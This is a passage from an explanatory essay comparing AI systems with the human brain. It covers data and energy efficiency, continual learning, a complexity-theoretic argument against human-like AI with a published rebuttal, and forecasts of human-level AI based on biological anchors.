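These results show that capable AI can be built without a theory of the brain. They don't show that AI matches humans at every task, because proofs suit AI unusually well. A system can attempt a proof thousands of times and learn from a checker which attempts worked, but nobody has such a checker for raising a child or running a hospital.

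### Where AI still differs from people

People learn from much less data than language models do. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common estimate, a child has heard or read fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, so the model was trained on over 100,000 times as many. Children also learn from what they see, but children born blind still learn to talk and reason. The difference matters most in subjects where there is little data to learn from, and less in mathematics, where a system can generate its own practice problems.

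Most AI systems also stop learning when developers release them, in the sense that their weights no longer change. A person's synapses change all day, but a language model's weights normally stay the same however many conversations it has, much like a brain copy with fixed synapses. The model can still do a lot by writing things down. In the Fermat project, for example, each new piece of code could build on the finished ones. But notes are a clumsy substitute for a skill, just as written instructions are a clumsy way to learn to ride a bicycle.

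Continuing to train a network on new material tends to make it forget the old. A partial remedy came from neuroscience. Studies of mice suggested that brains protect the synapses that hold important memories, and in 2017 DeepMind researchers did something similar by making a network's most important weights harder to change. According to Quanta Magazine, a group at Newcastle University has proposed giving networks an equivalent of neuromodulators for the same purpose. If neuroscience makes another large contribution to AI, it is likely to be in continual learning.

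The energy comparison depends on what one counts. Zador and colleagues give over 1,000 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, a language model from 2020. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, so training GPT-3 took nearly 300 times as much energy as a brain uses while a person grows up. Later models have needed far more. However, developers train a model once and can then run as many copies as they have chips for, whereas every person has to grow up separately. One could also count the energy used over the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the brain.

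The brain is energy-efficient partly because neurons use little energy for signalling when they aren't firing. *Brain-AI convergence* (2026) suggests that making AI work more like the brain, in areas where the two are already similar, could make it more efficient. That would be a good reason to study the brain, but making AI more efficient is a different goal from making it more capable.

### A theorem against human-like AI

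Some cognitive scientists think the whole approach is bound to fail. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking is a kind of computation, but say they have proved that learning from human data cannot feasibly produce a human-like or human-level mind. In their view, any AI built in the next few decades would be a "decoy".

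They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. They make the task easy for her. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a suitable program definitely exists. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

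Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is something a person might do. The program only has to beat that chance by a small margin, ε(n), where n is the length of the situation's description. The margin may shrink as n grows, but not too quickly. Dr Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time.

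The argument that she can't do this in a reasonable time goes as follows:

1. Suppose that she has a fast method that works.
2. Consider a different puzzle. Someone supplies strings of binary digits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Which is it?
3. Run Dr Ingenia's method on the strings several times, test the resulting programs on fresh strings and keep the best one.
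4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If not, none does. So her method would solve the puzzle quickly.
5. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is NP-hard, which means that a fast solution would also give fast solutions to a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none.
6. So Dr Ingenia has no such method.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the third step. Dr Ingenia's method had to work on human behaviour, but the puzzle's strings can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, and could even come from a code designed to be unbreakable. A method might learn how people behave and still be useless on such strings, so its failure on them would not show that it cannot learn human behaviour.

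Guerzhoy adds that the same reasoning would "prove" that no computer can learn to recognise objects in photographs, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Computers can do both because photographs have a lot of structure, and a network that suits that structure learns it easily. Human behaviour has structure too; for instance, chess players make legal moves.

Defenders of the theorem could answer that people can follow any procedure, including an unbreakable code, so human behaviour includes the hard cases too. Guerzhoy doubts this, because working memory is small and people usually need pen and paper for anything complicated. If the data include what they write down, the procedure may be easy to learn. The proof could perhaps be repaired, but someone would first have to define human behaviour mathematically, which nobody has done. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like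 AI is possible.

The objection succeeds because van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no fast method can learn everything, which no child can do either. Children learn to behave like people because their brains suit the task, and nothing in the theorem rules out a machine that suits it too.

Even a repaired theorem would apply only to learning by imitation, and practising against a proof checker doesn't train a system to match what people do. Van Rooij and colleagues predict that AI will look impressive and then fail rigorous tests of human-likeness, and they may well be right. But AI has passed a rigorous test of ability by producing proofs that a computer has checked.

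### What this means for forecasts

Human-level AI could arrive before we understand the brain. The neuroscientists' typical answer of 2125 for human brain emulation is no reason to rule out human-level AI in 2030. If emulation works, its date is closer to a latest date for human-level AI, since a working emulation of a person would itself be human-level AI. But strictly human-like AI, with human motives and a human way of learning, may still depend on advances in neuroscience.

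Some forecasters use the brain in another way, as a yardstick for computing power. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which estimates when someone could afford to train AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Starting from Carlsmith's figure of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, Cotra compared several guesses about how much computing the training would take. The lowest multiplies that speed by the roughly 10⁹ seconds in the first 30 years of life, which gives 10²⁴ operations. The highest, about 10⁴¹, counts everything that animals' nervous systems computed during evolution. Cotra then estimated how quickly chips, algorithms and budgets would improve, and put the chance that someone could afford the training by about 2050 at 50%. In 2022 she moved the date to about 2040.

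Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the lowest anchor. GPT-4 was still well short of human-level, so a childhood's worth of computing wasn't enough with the methods of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected in 2021 that we can learn little from such anchors, because a machine that works differently from a brain could need far more or far less computing, and better methods change the amount. Cotra's range spans a factor of 10¹⁷, which partly allows for this uncertainty. But her method takes only a few rough quantities from biology, so its dates wouldn't change if neuroscientists made no further progress.
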